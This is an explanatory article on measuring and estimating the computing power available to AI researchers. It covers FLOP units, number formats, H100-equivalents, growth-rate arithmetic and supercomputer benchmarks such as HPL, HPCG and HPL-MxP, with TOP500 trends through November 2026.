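# Computing power available to AI researchers: its growth, and how to estimate it for a given year

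## What compute is, and four meanings of "available to researchers"

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run AI systems. It is one of the main inputs to AI research, along with data and algorithms, and is easier to measure than either. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimates that the compute used to train notable AI models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. Forecasters and historians of the field often want a figure for a particular past or future year, but nobody keeps such a record. Chip makers publish the speed of their chips, a few lists rank the largest machines, and AI companies disclose a little about their spending and electricity use. To estimate compute for a year such as 1985 or 2026, researchers start from records like these and convert them into computing power.

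An estimate of compute can go wrong before any conversion begins, either because people mix up the units or because they use "compute available to researchers" for quantities that differ by a factor of more than a million.

### Operations, speed and quantity

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. AI programs mostly work on floating-point numbers, which resemble scientific notation in that some bits hold the leading digits and others an exponent. One operation on such numbers is a FLOP.

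FLOP is a unit of quantity, like litres of water. The speed of a chip or machine is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), like litres per minute from a tap. Quantity equals speed multiplied by time, so converting one into the other requires a duration. In March 2025 the fastest AI supercomputer known to Pilz and colleagues was Colossus, xAI's (now SpaceXAI's) cluster of 200,000 chips, with a peak speed of 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Peak speed assumes that every arithmetic unit is always in use. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 5 × 10⁵ seconds, or about six days. At a third of that speed, it takes about seventeen days.

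Spelling adds to the confusion, because "FLOPS" with a capital S usually means operations per second, while "FLOPs" is usually the plural of FLOP, and some authors use the two interchangeably. Older AI papers also use the petaflop/s-day, which is an amount of computation, although its name sounds like a speed. It equals 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day (86,400 seconds), or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

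Counting conventions also differ. Most of a neural network's arithmetic consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays from 2021, points out that some people count this multiply-add as one operation and others as two. Chip makers count it as two. An estimate will be off by a factor of two if it uses one convention for the program's operations and the other for the chip's speed.

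An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of these operations in parallel. The best known are Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium series and Nvidia's GPUs, which descend from graphics chips. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI, estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. These chips vary so much in speed that their number alone is a poor measure of computing power.

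### Number formats and the H100-equivalent

A chip's speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits store each number. FP64 uses 64 bits, FP32 uses 32, and so on down to FP8. Fewer bits mean less precision and less data to move, and as a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. Scientific simulation often needs FP64, but neural networks tolerate much lower precision, so training has moved from FP32 to FP16 and partly to FP8.

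Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 and the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, shows how much the choice matters. Its peak speeds, in trillions of operations per second, are:

| Number format | Dense | With sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 67 | – |
| FP32 | 67 | – |
| FP16 | 989 | 1,979 |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 3,958 |

"Sparsity" is a feature that doubles the nominal speed on networks in which a regular pattern of the numbers is zero. "Dense" speeds exclude it and are the right ones for most estimates. NVIDIA's published specification for the H100 gives the sparse figures for the AI formats, marked only by an asterisk, so the reader has to halve them. (The preliminary figures in NVIDIA (2022), published when the company introduced the chip, list both speeds for FP16, rounded to 1,000 dense and 2,000 sparse.) The number 1,979 therefore appears in the literature as both the sparse FP16 speed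 and the dense FP8 speed. Anyone who copies the largest figure on the sheet overstates the dense FP16 speed by a factor of four. Comparing an AI cluster with a machine on the TOP500 list of supercomputers leads to the opposite error, because the list's benchmark, HPL, runs in FP64, and an H100 is about fifteen times faster in dense FP16 than in FP64.

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is an amount of AI hardware with the same peak speed as one H100, about 989 trillion dense FP16 operations per second. Epoch AI's database *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 performs 1,299 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according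 to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so each one counts as 0.66 H100e.

Definitions vary slightly. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI progress scenario AI 2027, multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, which gives one H100 about 15,800 units. The result is about the same at 16 bits (989 × 16) and at 8 bits (1,979 × 8), so the methods agree for the H100 and for every other chip that doubles its speed when the bits halve. They differ only for chips that don't, such as older ones without fast 8-bit arithmetic.

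The larger weakness is that all these conversions use theoretical speeds. Chips also have to fetch data from memory and exchange it with one another, so two fleets with equal H100e can differ a good deal in how much work they do. In an example from November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times over one year by an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. H100e is a better guide to capacity for training, which keeps the arithmetic units busier.

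### Growth factors and doubling times

Writers on compute give growth either as an annual factor or as a doubling time. If a quantity multiplies by g each year, then after T months it has multiplied by g^(T/12). Setting that equal to 2 and solving for T gives

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

Pilz and colleagues found g = 2.5 for leading AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2025, which gives a doubling time of 12 × 0.693 / 0.916, or about nine months. A doubling time of T months gives a yearly growth factor of g = 2^(12/T), so doubling every seven months means growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. A factor of 2.5 is an increase of 150%, not 250%. The two are easy to confuse, and the error grows quickly when compounded over several years.

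The same algebra gives a growth rate from two dated observations. By Epoch AI's count, the largest AI data center had about 100,000 H100e in early September 2024 and about 760,000 in late May 2026. That is a 7.6-fold increase, or 2.9 doublings, in just under 21 months, so capacity doubled about every seven months.

Growth factors multiply, so it is easy to split a trend into its causes. Pilz and colleagues attribute their growth factor of 2.5 a year to two nearly equal causes: each year there are 1.6 times as many chips, and each chip is 1.6 times as fast. Either cause alone would double performance in about 18 months, and together they double it in about nine months.

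### Four quantities under one name

"The compute available to AI researchers in 2025" can mean the largest single machine, the world's whole stock of AI chips, what one leading developer can use, or what an ordinary researcher can use. At the end of 2025, these ranged from more than ten million H100e for the world's stock to less than one for an ordinary researcher.

The size of the largest machine matters to someone who wants to know how big a training run anyone could carry out. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecasting model, which *Transformative AI and Compute* examines, addressed this question by estimating the year when somebody could first afford the compute to train a transformative model, one that would change the world economy. At the end of 2025 the largest site, which Amazon had built in Indiana for the AI company Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e. By November 2026 the largest was SpaceXAI's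 Colossus 2. Epoch AI puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, and its *Huawei Horinger* entry gives that site 81,000 H100e, which implies roughly 1.2 million for Colossus 2. A site is not always one machine, though. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about ten kilometres apart as one data center, whether or not a network joins them, whereas Pilz and colleagues require a system on one contiguous campus that can support large-scale training. A developer can also spread a training run over several sites, so the largest machine is not a strict limit on the size of a run.

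The world's stock of AI chips affects how many experiments the field as a whole can run, how many users it can serve, and how many AI agents it can run at once. The stock includes chips that recommend advertisements and answer chatbot queries, so using it to estimate compute for research requires an estimate of research's share. Some chips that have been sold are also not yet running, because installation takes time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* puts the stock in operation at the end of 2025 at about 16 million H100e if installation takes one quarter after delivery, and about 12 million if it takes two.

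The relevant quantity for the pace of progress at the frontier is the compute a single developer can use, because its researchers draw on the company's fleet for hundreds of experiments as well as for the final training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for five developers at the end of 2025, ranging from 615,000 H100e for SpaceXAI to 1.74 million for OpenAI, with a 90% interval for OpenAI of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI's fleet was nearly four times the size of the largest single site and between a tenth and a seventh of the world's stock. These estimates include rented chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, so a count by owner would give them almost none. The estimates also include compute used to serve products, which reportedly took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, with research and development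 taking the other half.

The compute available to an ordinary researcher, at a university or working alone, depends on their budget, since they don't own a fleet of chips. Epoch AI reports that one-year rentals of an H100 cost a little over $2 an hour during 2024. At $2, a grant of $10,000 buys 5,000 chip-hours, equivalent to 0.57 of an H100 running all year. A forecaster can use this quantity to estimate how many people can try out an idea, and how soon outsiders can repeat or check a leading company's work. The evidence for it is thinner and mostly indirect. In a dataset that covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, Pilz and colleagues found that the public sector's share of AI supercomputer performance had fallen below 20% by 2025, while industry's had doubled since 2019 to 80%. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's tally of the chips named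 in open research papers, lists 998 mentions of Apple chips in 2026, against 472 of AMD chips. Apple sells personal computers, so a fair amount of published work evidently involves them.

The growth rate of one of these quantities can't be assumed to hold for another, even though some of the rates coincide. The computing power of leading supercomputers grew 2.5 times a year from 2019 to 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the new capacity chip makers add worldwide each quarter has also grown 2.5 times a year since 2024. But OpenAI's fleet grew about 4.5 times in 2025 alone. Applying the growth rate of world chip sales to OpenAI's compute at the start of that year would have predicted little more than half of what the company had a year later.

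### The formula for a year's compute

Chip counts and H100e describe speed at one date. To say how much computation researchers carried out over a year, multiply five factors:

annual compute = average number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × share given to research × seconds in a year

Utilization is the share of peak speed that a workload turns into useful operations. The evidence for the factors comes from different places:

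- Average number of chips: sales records, satellite images of data centers, and companies' disclosures of electrical power or cloud spending.
- Peak speed per chip: the manufacturer's specification, dense, in the format the work uses.
- Utilization: measurements that developers publish from their training runs, and timed benchmarks.
- Share given to research: company accounts and press reports on how spending divides between research and products.
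- Seconds in a year: the calendar, 31.5 million.

A developer that averages one million H100s, runs them at the one-third utilization Cotra assumed, and uses half the fleet for research gets 10⁶ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 1/3 × 1/2 × 3.15 × 10⁷, or about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, for research in a year. The researcher with the $10,000 grant averages 0.57 chips and uses all of that for research, which at the same utilization gives about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a millionth as much.

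The average number of chips in a fast-growing fleet is easy to get wrong. OpenAI began 2025 with about 386,000 H100e and ended it with 1.74 million. If the fleet grew at a constant percentage rate, its average size over the year was the difference between the two figures divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio, or about 900,000. Using the year-end figure for the whole year would nearly double the estimate of the year's compute, while using the midpoint, 1.06 million, would overstate it by only 18%.

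Peak speed and utilization must also refer to the same number format. A run that reaches 400 trillion operations per second on each H100 has a utilization of 40% against the dense FP16 peak and 20% against the dense FP8 peak. Multiplying either peak by its own utilization gives the correct speed, but using one format's peak with the other's utilization gives a result twice or half as large.

The formula gives the number of physical operations. Some authors adjust this number for better algorithms, which achieve more with each operation, and call the result "effective compute". In Cotra's model, for example, the compute affordable in a given year is the product of three terms: the operations a dollar buys, the dollars someone is willing to spend, and a factor for how much more an operation achieves than it did in 2020. Engineers also use "effective" for the speed a machine reaches on real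 work, as opposed to its peak, and Nvidia has used it for speeds with sparsity. From here on, "effective compute" means compute adjusted for algorithms, and "sustained performance" means the speed a machine reaches on real work.

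## What the supercomputer benchmarks and lists measure

The longest public record of sustained performance is the TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest computers that their owners have submitted. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), it began in 1993 as an exercise for a small conference in Mannheim, Germany. Its compilers made a second list later that year, saw how much they could learn by comparing the two, and have published a new list every June and November since.

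Each entry gives the machine's speed on a benchmark, a standard program for comparing machines. Other lists use other benchmarks, and the same machine can reach 80% of its peak speed on one benchmark and less than 1% on another.

### How HPL works

The TOP500 ranks machines by HPL (High Performance Linpack). HPL grew out of a small test that appeared in 1979 in the user's guide to Linpack, a software package for linear algebra. It times the solution of n equations with n unknowns. The system is dense, which means that practically every unknown appears in every equation. A run has four steps:

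1. The operator chooses n, and the program fills an n × n table with random coefficients in FP64.
2. The program eliminates the unknowns one at a time by subtracting multiples of one equation from the others, then works backwards to find all the values.
3. It checks that the answer satisfies the equations to the accuracy expected of FP64.
4. It divides (2/3)n³, the approximate number of operations, by the time taken in seconds.

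The operation count follows from the second step. When m equations remain, eliminating one unknown means updating about m² coefficients. Each update takes one multiplication and one subtraction, so the elimination takes about 2m² operations. Adding up 2m² as m falls from n to 1 gives about (2/3)n³ operations.

Every run's score is based on this number of operations, however many the program performs, so a shortcut would inflate the score. The rules in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* therefore exclude fast matrix multiplication methods, such as Strassen's, which need fewer operations. They also exclude programs that solve the system at low precision and then refine the answer, and programs that imitate floating-point arithmetic with integers.

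Operators may choose any n, but they usually take the largest table that fits in memory because larger problems keep the processors busier. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives 80% of total memory as a good first guess for the table's size.

A machine at the National Supercomputing Centre Singapore, 47th on the November 2026 list, makes a convenient example. TOP500 gives its n as 5,117,440 and its speed as 66.4 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is 10¹⁵ operations per second, and an exaflop/s is 10¹⁸). The entry doesn't give the running time, but the formula recovers it:

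operations = (2/3) × 5,117,440³ ≈ 8.9 × 10¹⁹

time = 8.9 × 10¹⁹ / (6.64 × 10¹⁶ per second) ≈ 1,350 seconds, or about 22 minutes

The same calculation works for the largest machine on the list, LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China. TOP500 gives n = 37,647,359 and a speed of 2.198 exaflop/s, so the run took 3.6 × 10²² operations and about four and a half hours. At 8 bytes per number, the table alone filled 11.3 petabytes. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, puts the machine's total memory at roughly 13 petabytes. (Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, introduced the Linpack benchmark.)

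### Measured speed and theoretical peak

TOP500 entries give two speeds. Rmax is the highest speed the machine reached on HPL. Rpeak is its theoretical peak, which comes from a calculation on paper:

Rpeak = number of cores × clock cycles per second × FP64 operations per core per cycle

LineShine has 13,789,440 processor cores running at 1.55 billion cycles per second. Dongarra's figure for the speed of each processor implies 128 operations per core per cycle. Multiplying the three gives 2.736 exaflop/s, the Rpeak on the list. Rmax is 2.198 exaflop/s, or 80% of Rpeak.

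In the June 2026 top ten, this ratio runs from 51% for Aurora, an American machine with Intel chips, to 82% for Japan's Fugaku. The ratio is slightly unreliable because TOP500 (2026) calculates Rpeak from the advertised clock rate, and many processors can temporarily run faster. Still, anyone who finds a supercomputer's speed in a news story should check whether it is Rmax or Rpeak, because mistaking Rpeak for Rmax would nearly double the estimate for Aurora.

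Like neural network training, HPL spends most of its time multiplying dense matrices. But it runs in FP64, so its score predicts a machine's speed on AI work only if one also knows how much faster the machine runs in lower precision.

### HPCG and the limits of memory

HPL suits modern processors because it reuses data. Its table holds n² numbers and the program performs about n³ operations on them, so a processor can do a lot of arithmetic with each number it fetches from memory. Many scientific programs can't reuse data this way. In *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems*, Heroux and Dongarra (2013) argued that HPL had become an increasingly unreliable guide to performance on a growing set of important applications, and proposed a second benchmark, HPCG (High Performance Conjugate Gradient).

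HPCG solves a sparse system, in which most coefficients are zero. The program starts from a guess and improves it in repeated passes, each of which multiplies the nonzero coefficients by a column of numbers. The processor uses each coefficient in only a couple of operations before it needs the next one. Doubling the size of the problem doubles both the arithmetic and the traffic from memory, as the HPCG project explains, so a larger problem doesn't raise the score as it does with HPL. Memory speed therefore largely determines the score.

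LineShine's hardware shows how severe the limit is. By Dongarra's figures, each processor can perform 60.3 trillion FP64 operations per second but can fetch only about 4 trillion bytes per second from its fastest memory. Each FP64 number takes 8 bytes, so about 500 billion numbers arrive per second. If each is used in one multiplication and one addition, the processor can perform at most about a trillion operations per second, or 1.7% of its peak. LineShine's HPCG score is lower, at 0.8% of its peak, which is unsurprising because the program also has to fetch the positions of the nonzero coefficients and other data.

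Real programs can run just as slowly. Dongarra describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. It reached 24.4 petaflop/s on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes (a node is a pair of processors with their memory), about 1% of those nodes' FP64 peak. A prediction of its speed based on HPL would have been more than 70 times too high.

HPCG greatly underestimates how fast a supercomputer can train large neural networks, because training reuses data heavily. It is more relevant to AI work limited by memory speed, such as generating text for a single user, when the chips must reread a model's parameters from memory for each word or part of a word. Even then it is only a rough guide, because AI models use smaller number formats than HPCG and mostly dense tables.

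### HPL-MxP and mixed precision

HPL-MxP (for "mixed precision") allows the low-precision arithmetic that HPL forbids. The program first solves a dense system in a fast format such as FP16, which gives an approximate answer. It then calculates the error in FP64, works out a correction, and repeats this until the answer is as accurate as an FP64 solution. As in HPL, the score is the standard operation count divided by the total time. Most of the operations are in low precision and run faster on the same hardware, so an exaflop/s on HPL-MxP represents much less hardware than an exaflop/s on HPL, and the two shouldn't be added together.

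HPL-MxP is the supercomputer benchmark closest to AI training, because it measures how fast a machine multiplies dense matrices of low-precision numbers. It probably overstates training speed, though. LineShine ran it in FP16 and reached 7.92 exaflop/s, about 72% of the 11 exaflop/s that Dongarra gives as the machine's FP16 peak. That share is more than twice what Cotra assumed for training.

The gap between two supercomputers can be much smaller on HPL-MxP than on HPL. CHIE-4, a cluster of Nvidia B200 chips owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, was only 21st on the June 2026 list, with an HPL speed of 135 petaflop/s. LineShine was 16 times as fast. But on HPL-MxP, CHIE-4 reached 3.3 exaflop/s, 24.4 times its HPL speed, and LineShine was only 2.4 times as fast.

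### LineShine and El Capitan

LineShine took first place in June 2026 from El Capitan, a machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that the US government uses to maintain its nuclear weapons. El Capitan relies on AMD accelerators, chips that specialise in parallel arithmetic. LineShine has none and runs entirely on Chinese general-purpose processors. Their June 2026 results, from TOP500, were:

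| | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical peak, FP64 (Rpeak) | 2.736 exaflop/s | 2.821 exaflop/s |
| HPL (Rmax) | 2.198 exaflop/s | 1.809 exaflop/s |
| HPL as a share of peak | 80% | 64% |
| HPCG | 22.0 petaflop/s | 17.4 petaflop/s |
| HPCG as a share of peak | 0.80% | 0.62% |
| HPL-MxP | 7.92 exaflop/s | 16.7 exaflop/s |
| Electrical power | 42.2 megawatts | 29.7 megawatts |

LineShine is 22% faster than El Capitan on HPL, although its peak is 3% lower, because it achieves a larger share of its peak. On HPL-MxP, El Capitan is 2.1 times as fast as LineShine, so it is very likely the more powerful machine for AI training, despite its lower rank.

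LineShine ran 3.6 times as fast in low precision as it did on HPL, compared with 9.2 times for El Capitan. TOP500 attributes LineShine's modest gain to its lack of dedicated accelerators. By Dongarra's figures, the machine's FP16 peak is only about four times its FP64 peak, compared with fifteen times for an H100, which left little room for a larger gain.

### Green500, Graph500 and MLPerf Training

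The Green500 ranks supercomputers by energy efficiency, calculated as HPL speed divided by electrical power. The result is usually given in gigaflops per watt. Because a watt is a joule per second, this is the same as billions of operations per joule. KAIROS, a small French machine, ranked first in June 2026 with 73.3, compared with 60.9 for El Capitan and 52.1 for LineShine. The second and third machines have the same design as KAIROS but are larger, and TOP500 notes that smaller installations are consistently slightly more efficient when the technology is identical.

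The Green500 figures are for FP64 operations, so they are a poor basis for estimating an AI data center's computing power from its electricity use. El Capitan performed 61 billion operations per joule on HPL. If it drew about the same power on HPL-MxP, it performed about 560 billion per joule on that benchmark, and the Green500 figure would underestimate such a machine's computing power for AI work by a factor of about nine.

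Graph500 builds a huge artificial network of points joined by lines, called edges, then searches outwards from a random starting point until it has visited every point it can reach. Its score is the number of edges it traverses per second. The task resembles analysing a social network or searching linked records. It involves almost no floating-point arithmetic, so the score is a poor predictor of the speed of neural networks, and no fixed factor converts traversed edges into FLOP.

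MLPerf Training is the most direct of these tests. MLCommons, an industry consortium, specifies a model, a dataset and a level of quality, and participants report how long their system takes to train the model to that level. The result reflects everything that affects a real training run, including memory, communication between chips, software, and the number of training steps required. Converting this time to a speed requires a separate estimate of the total FLOP used in training. If a model takes 10²² FLOP to train and a system reaches the target in 20 minutes (1,200 seconds), the system sustained about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

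MLPerf Training is less useful for estimating how much compute exists. Participants, many of them chip makers and cloud companies, decide how many chips to enter, and that number may be unrelated to the size of their fleets. MLCommons also replaces the benchmark's models as the field changes, so results from different years don't form a single series.

### Machines missing from the TOP500

A supercomputer appears on the TOP500 only if its owner runs HPL and submits the result. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) reports that most companies building massive AI supercomputers, a group that includes Microsoft, Amazon and Google, choose not to compete. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that the Chinese machine, LineShine, would not make the top five if those companies competed.

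A rough calculation supports Goodrich. Microsoft did submit one H100 cluster, Eagle, which ranked seventh in June 2026 and reached 66% of its FP64 peak on HPL. At the H100's FP64 speed, the 200,000 chips that Colossus had in March 2025 would have a peak of 13.4 exaflop/s, and 66% of that is about 9 exaflop/s, or four times LineShine's score. Colossus might well be less efficient than Eagle because it is so much larger, but even at half Eagle's efficiency it would have scored twice as high as LineShine, more than a year before LineShine appeared on the list.

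Companies have little reason to take part. An HPL run occupies the whole machine, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*, calls it a distraction for privately held clusters. If a run on 200,000 chips took as long as LineShine's and each chip could otherwise earn $2 an hour, the run would cost $1.8 million in lost revenue, not counting practice runs. Publishing the result would also reveal the cluster's size to competitors.

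Some AI clusters would do badly on the TOP500 list or might not qualify for it. Several recent AI chips have little FP64 hardware, and the rules forbid compensating by emulating FP64 with integer arithmetic. TOP500's submission rules also require a general-purpose system that can solve a range of scientific problems, which could exclude machines made only for neural networks.

A Chinese machine first topped the list in 2010, and Sunway TaihuLight still led it in 2017. China then stopped submitting new systems as the United States tightened export controls on chips. Reuters dates the break to 2023, while Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* puts it at around 2021. Two of the country's largest machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, never appeared on the list. The list therefore made Chinese supercomputing look as if it had stalled during those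 years.

LineShine's debut only partly closed this gap. China has 18 systems on the November 2026 list, against 163 for the United States, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). TOP500 (2026) received no submissions of other large Chinese systems for that edition. LineShine is also not China's largest machine for AI work. Its 8-bit peak in Dongarra's report is about 40 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 20,000 H100e, which is a quarter of Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia.

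The 500 systems on the November 2026 list together reached 19.57 exaflop/s on HPL, according to 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*. About 440,000 H100s could match that if they ran HPL as efficiently as Eagle. By this crude comparison, the list amounts to less than 4% of the world's stock of AI chips in operation at the end of 2025. The list's organisers say that growth has moved to "AI factories", the industry's name for large AI data centers, according to a Network World report cited by 翁. Only 27 systems were new to the November list, the fewest in its history.

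### What HPL is still good for

HPL's main advantage is continuity. TOP500 chose the Linpack benchmark because it was already widely used and results existed for almost all relevant systems. The list has ranked machines by the same kind of problem since 1993, with only the problem's size increasing. The fastest machine of 1993, Fujitsu's NWT, solved 31,920 equations at 124.5 billion operations per second, which by the formula took about three minutes. Dividing LineShine's score by NWT's therefore compares speeds on the same kind of work 33 years apart. No AI benchmark offers similar continuity, and even the HPCG project says it does not intend to eliminate HPL.

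The scores are also fairly hard to fake. The program checks its own answer, and TOP500 contacts a random sample of sites to verify suppliers' reports. TOP500 also limits how much of a vendor's listed performance can come from machines on its own premises, and disqualifies systems whose main purpose is a high ranking. But when a system had not been measured, TOP500 has sometimes estimated its score by interpolating between two measured systems or using the result of the next smaller model.

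These strengths matter most for the 1990s and 2000s, when national laboratories and universities owned most of the largest machines and chips did not yet have special units for low-precision AI arithmetic. For those years, Rmax is a reasonable starting point for estimating the power of the largest machine any researcher could have used. For the 2020s, it is useful mainly for public scientific machines.

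Linpack results from before 1993 need more care, because the name covers several tests. The original test involved solving 100 equations with a program that could not be changed. A later version used 1,000 equations, and experts could tune the code. The NEC SX-2, a Japanese supercomputer of the mid-1980s, scored 46 million operations per second on the first and 885 million on the second, with a theoretical peak of 1,300 million. Comparing one machine's peak with another's score on the 100-equation test could therefore make an estimate for 1985 wrong by a factor of 28.

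Software affects the old scores too, so a higher score doesn't always mean better hardware. The Cray-1's score on the 100-equation test rose 3.5-fold, from 3.4 million operations per second in 1979 to 12 million in 1983, with the same number of processors and the same clock rate. Nobody was allowed to alter the program, so the gain most likely came from better compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions.

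## How fast the leading machines have grown

The TOP500 has recorded the leading machine's HPL speed since 1993, and manufacturers' peak speeds extend the record back to the Cray-1A of 1977. *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant*, The Next Platform's comparison of what flagship machines cost, credits the Cray-1A with essentially creating the supercomputer market. LineShine's peak speed is about 17 billion times that of the Cray-1A.

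### Fifty years of scientific supercomputers

In the table, the two Cray speeds are theoretical peaks and the others are HPL results from the first list each machine led.

| Date | Machine | Speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Cray-1A, United States | 1.6 × 10⁸ |
| 1985 | Cray-2, United States | 1.9 × 10⁹ |
| June 1993 | CM-5, United States | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ |
| June 1997 | ASCI Red, United States | 1.07 × 10¹² |
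| June 2002 | Earth Simulator, Japan | 3.59 × 10¹³ |
| June 2008 | Roadrunner, United States | 1.03 × 10¹⁵ |
| June 2013 | Tianhe-2, China | 3.39 × 10¹⁶ |
| June 2018 | Summit, United States | 1.22 × 10¹⁷ |
| June 2022 | Frontier, United States | 1.10 × 10¹⁸ |
| November 2024 | El Capitan, United States | 1.74 × 10¹⁸ |
| June 2026 | LineShine, China (still first in November) | 2.20 × 10¹⁸ |

The yearly growth factor between two rows is the ratio of their speeds raised to the power 1/n, where n is the number of years between them. Tianhe-2 was about 567,000 times as fast as the CM-5 of twenty years earlier, and 567,000^(1/20) is 1.94, so the record nearly doubled every year. Between June 2013 and November 2026 it rose only 65-fold, or by a factor of 1.37 a year. The doubling time lengthened from under 13 months to about 27 months. If the old pace had continued, the fastest machine would now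 reach about 250 exaflop/s, more than a hundred times LineShine's score.

Growth from 1993 to 2013 was also unusually fast compared with earlier years. The CM-5 had a theoretical peak of 131 gigaflop/s (a gigaflop/s is 10⁹ operations per second), about 820 times the Cray-1A's, so peak speed grew by a factor of 1.5 a year between the two machines. During the fast period, designers moved from a few expensive processors to thousands of cheaper ones working in parallel.

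These rates depend somewhat on the dates chosen, because a new machine can double the record at once. Starting the later period with Titan, the fastest machine in November 2012, raises that period's rate from 1.37 to 1.41, which is still far below the earlier rate.

Electricity and money probably explain much of the slowdown. The Next Platform notes that processors' clock speeds stalled about 25 years ago, so faster machines have needed more processors and therefore more power. A 2024 analysis by Benhari and colleagues, cited by Pilz and colleagues, found that the energy efficiency of the most efficient TOP500 machines improved by a factor of 1.31 a year from 2013 to 2023. Dividing 1.37 by 1.31 suggests that the power supplied to the leading machine grew only about 5% a year. Budgets also grew slowly, since governments paid for most of these machines. Adjusted for inflation, a Cray-1A cost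 $36.8 million and El Capitan about $600 million, an increase of roughly 6% a year.

Pilz and colleagues give a different growth rate for the fastest TOP500 machine, 1.45 times a year between 1994 and 2023, which they take from Benhari and colleagues. They also give 2.35 for the same rate in a footnote. At 1.45 times a year, the top score would have grown about 50,000-fold in those 29 years, but it rose several million-fold, or about 1.7 times a year. The 1.45 figure is close to the rate since 2013 but far too low for the whole period.

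For a year between two rows, assuming a constant yearly growth factor gives a better estimate of the record than simple averaging. June 2005 is halfway between the Earth Simulator and Roadrunner, so the estimate is the square root of the product of their speeds, 1.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This is 40% higher than the 1.37 × 10¹⁴ scored by that month's leader, BlueGene/L. A simple average would have given 5.3 × 10¹⁴, almost four times BlueGene/L's speed.

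### The fastest machine, the whole list and the 500th machine

Besides the speed of the top machine, the TOP500 tracks the combined speed of all 500 machines, which covers more of the world's scientific computing, and the speed of the machine in last place, which shows what a well-funded but unexceptional institution could buy.

| | June 1993 (FLOP/s) | June 2013 (FLOP/s) | November 2026 (FLOP/s) | Growth a year, 1993–2013 | Growth a year, 2013–2026 |
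|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest machine | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ | 3.39 × 10¹⁶ | 2.20 × 10¹⁸ | 1.94 | 1.37 |
| All 500 machines | 1.1 × 10¹² | 2.23 × 10¹⁷ | 1.96 × 10¹⁹ | 1.84 | 1.40 |
| 500th machine | 4.2 × 10⁸ | 9.66 × 10¹³ | 2.86 × 10¹⁵ | 1.85 | 1.29 |

All three slowed after 2013, so the slowdown isn't explained by which machine happened to lead. The 500th machine slowed most. The leader was about 140 times as fast as the 500th in 1993, 350 times in 2013 and 770 times in November 2026. Applying the leader's growth rate to an ordinary computing centre will therefore overstate the centre's growth.

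One large machine can still move the combined speed, even though the total seems a smoother measure than the record. The total rose from 14.99 exaflop/s in November 2025 to 18.73 in June 2026, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), an increase of 25% in about seven months. LineShine alone supplied 59% of the increase, and HPC7, owned by the Italian energy company Eni, another 15%. The total then rose only 4.4%, to 19.57 exaflop/s, in November 2026. Annualising either change would give a misleading rate. Over the full year the total grew by 31%, and without LineShine it would have grown by 16%.

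### The November 2026 list

The ten fastest machines on the November list were the same as in June. Only 27 of the 500 systems were new, which TOP500 (2026) describes as the lowest number ever by a wide margin. *AMD chips power 191 supercomputers as rankings shift* (Tarre, 2026) reports AMD's count of 44 new systems on the June list.

Speeds still rose in the rest of the list. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) puts the 500th machine at 2.857 petaflop/s, up 7.3% since June, and the threshold for the top 50 at 55.81 petaflop/s, up 12%. The fastest newcomer was HANGANG, a South Korean machine with Nvidia chips, which entered in 12th place at 342.6 petaflop/s, equal to about two-fifths of the increase in the list's combined speed.

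*China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) links the lull to AI data centers, which are taking up new hardware. *Ефект плато в ексафлопсну еру. Що показав 68-й рейтинг TOP500* (Компьютерное Обозрение, 2026) also cites investment shifting towards AI, along with the maturity of the current generation of technology. ServerNews mentions only maturity, with the leaders keeping their places and few newcomers arriving.

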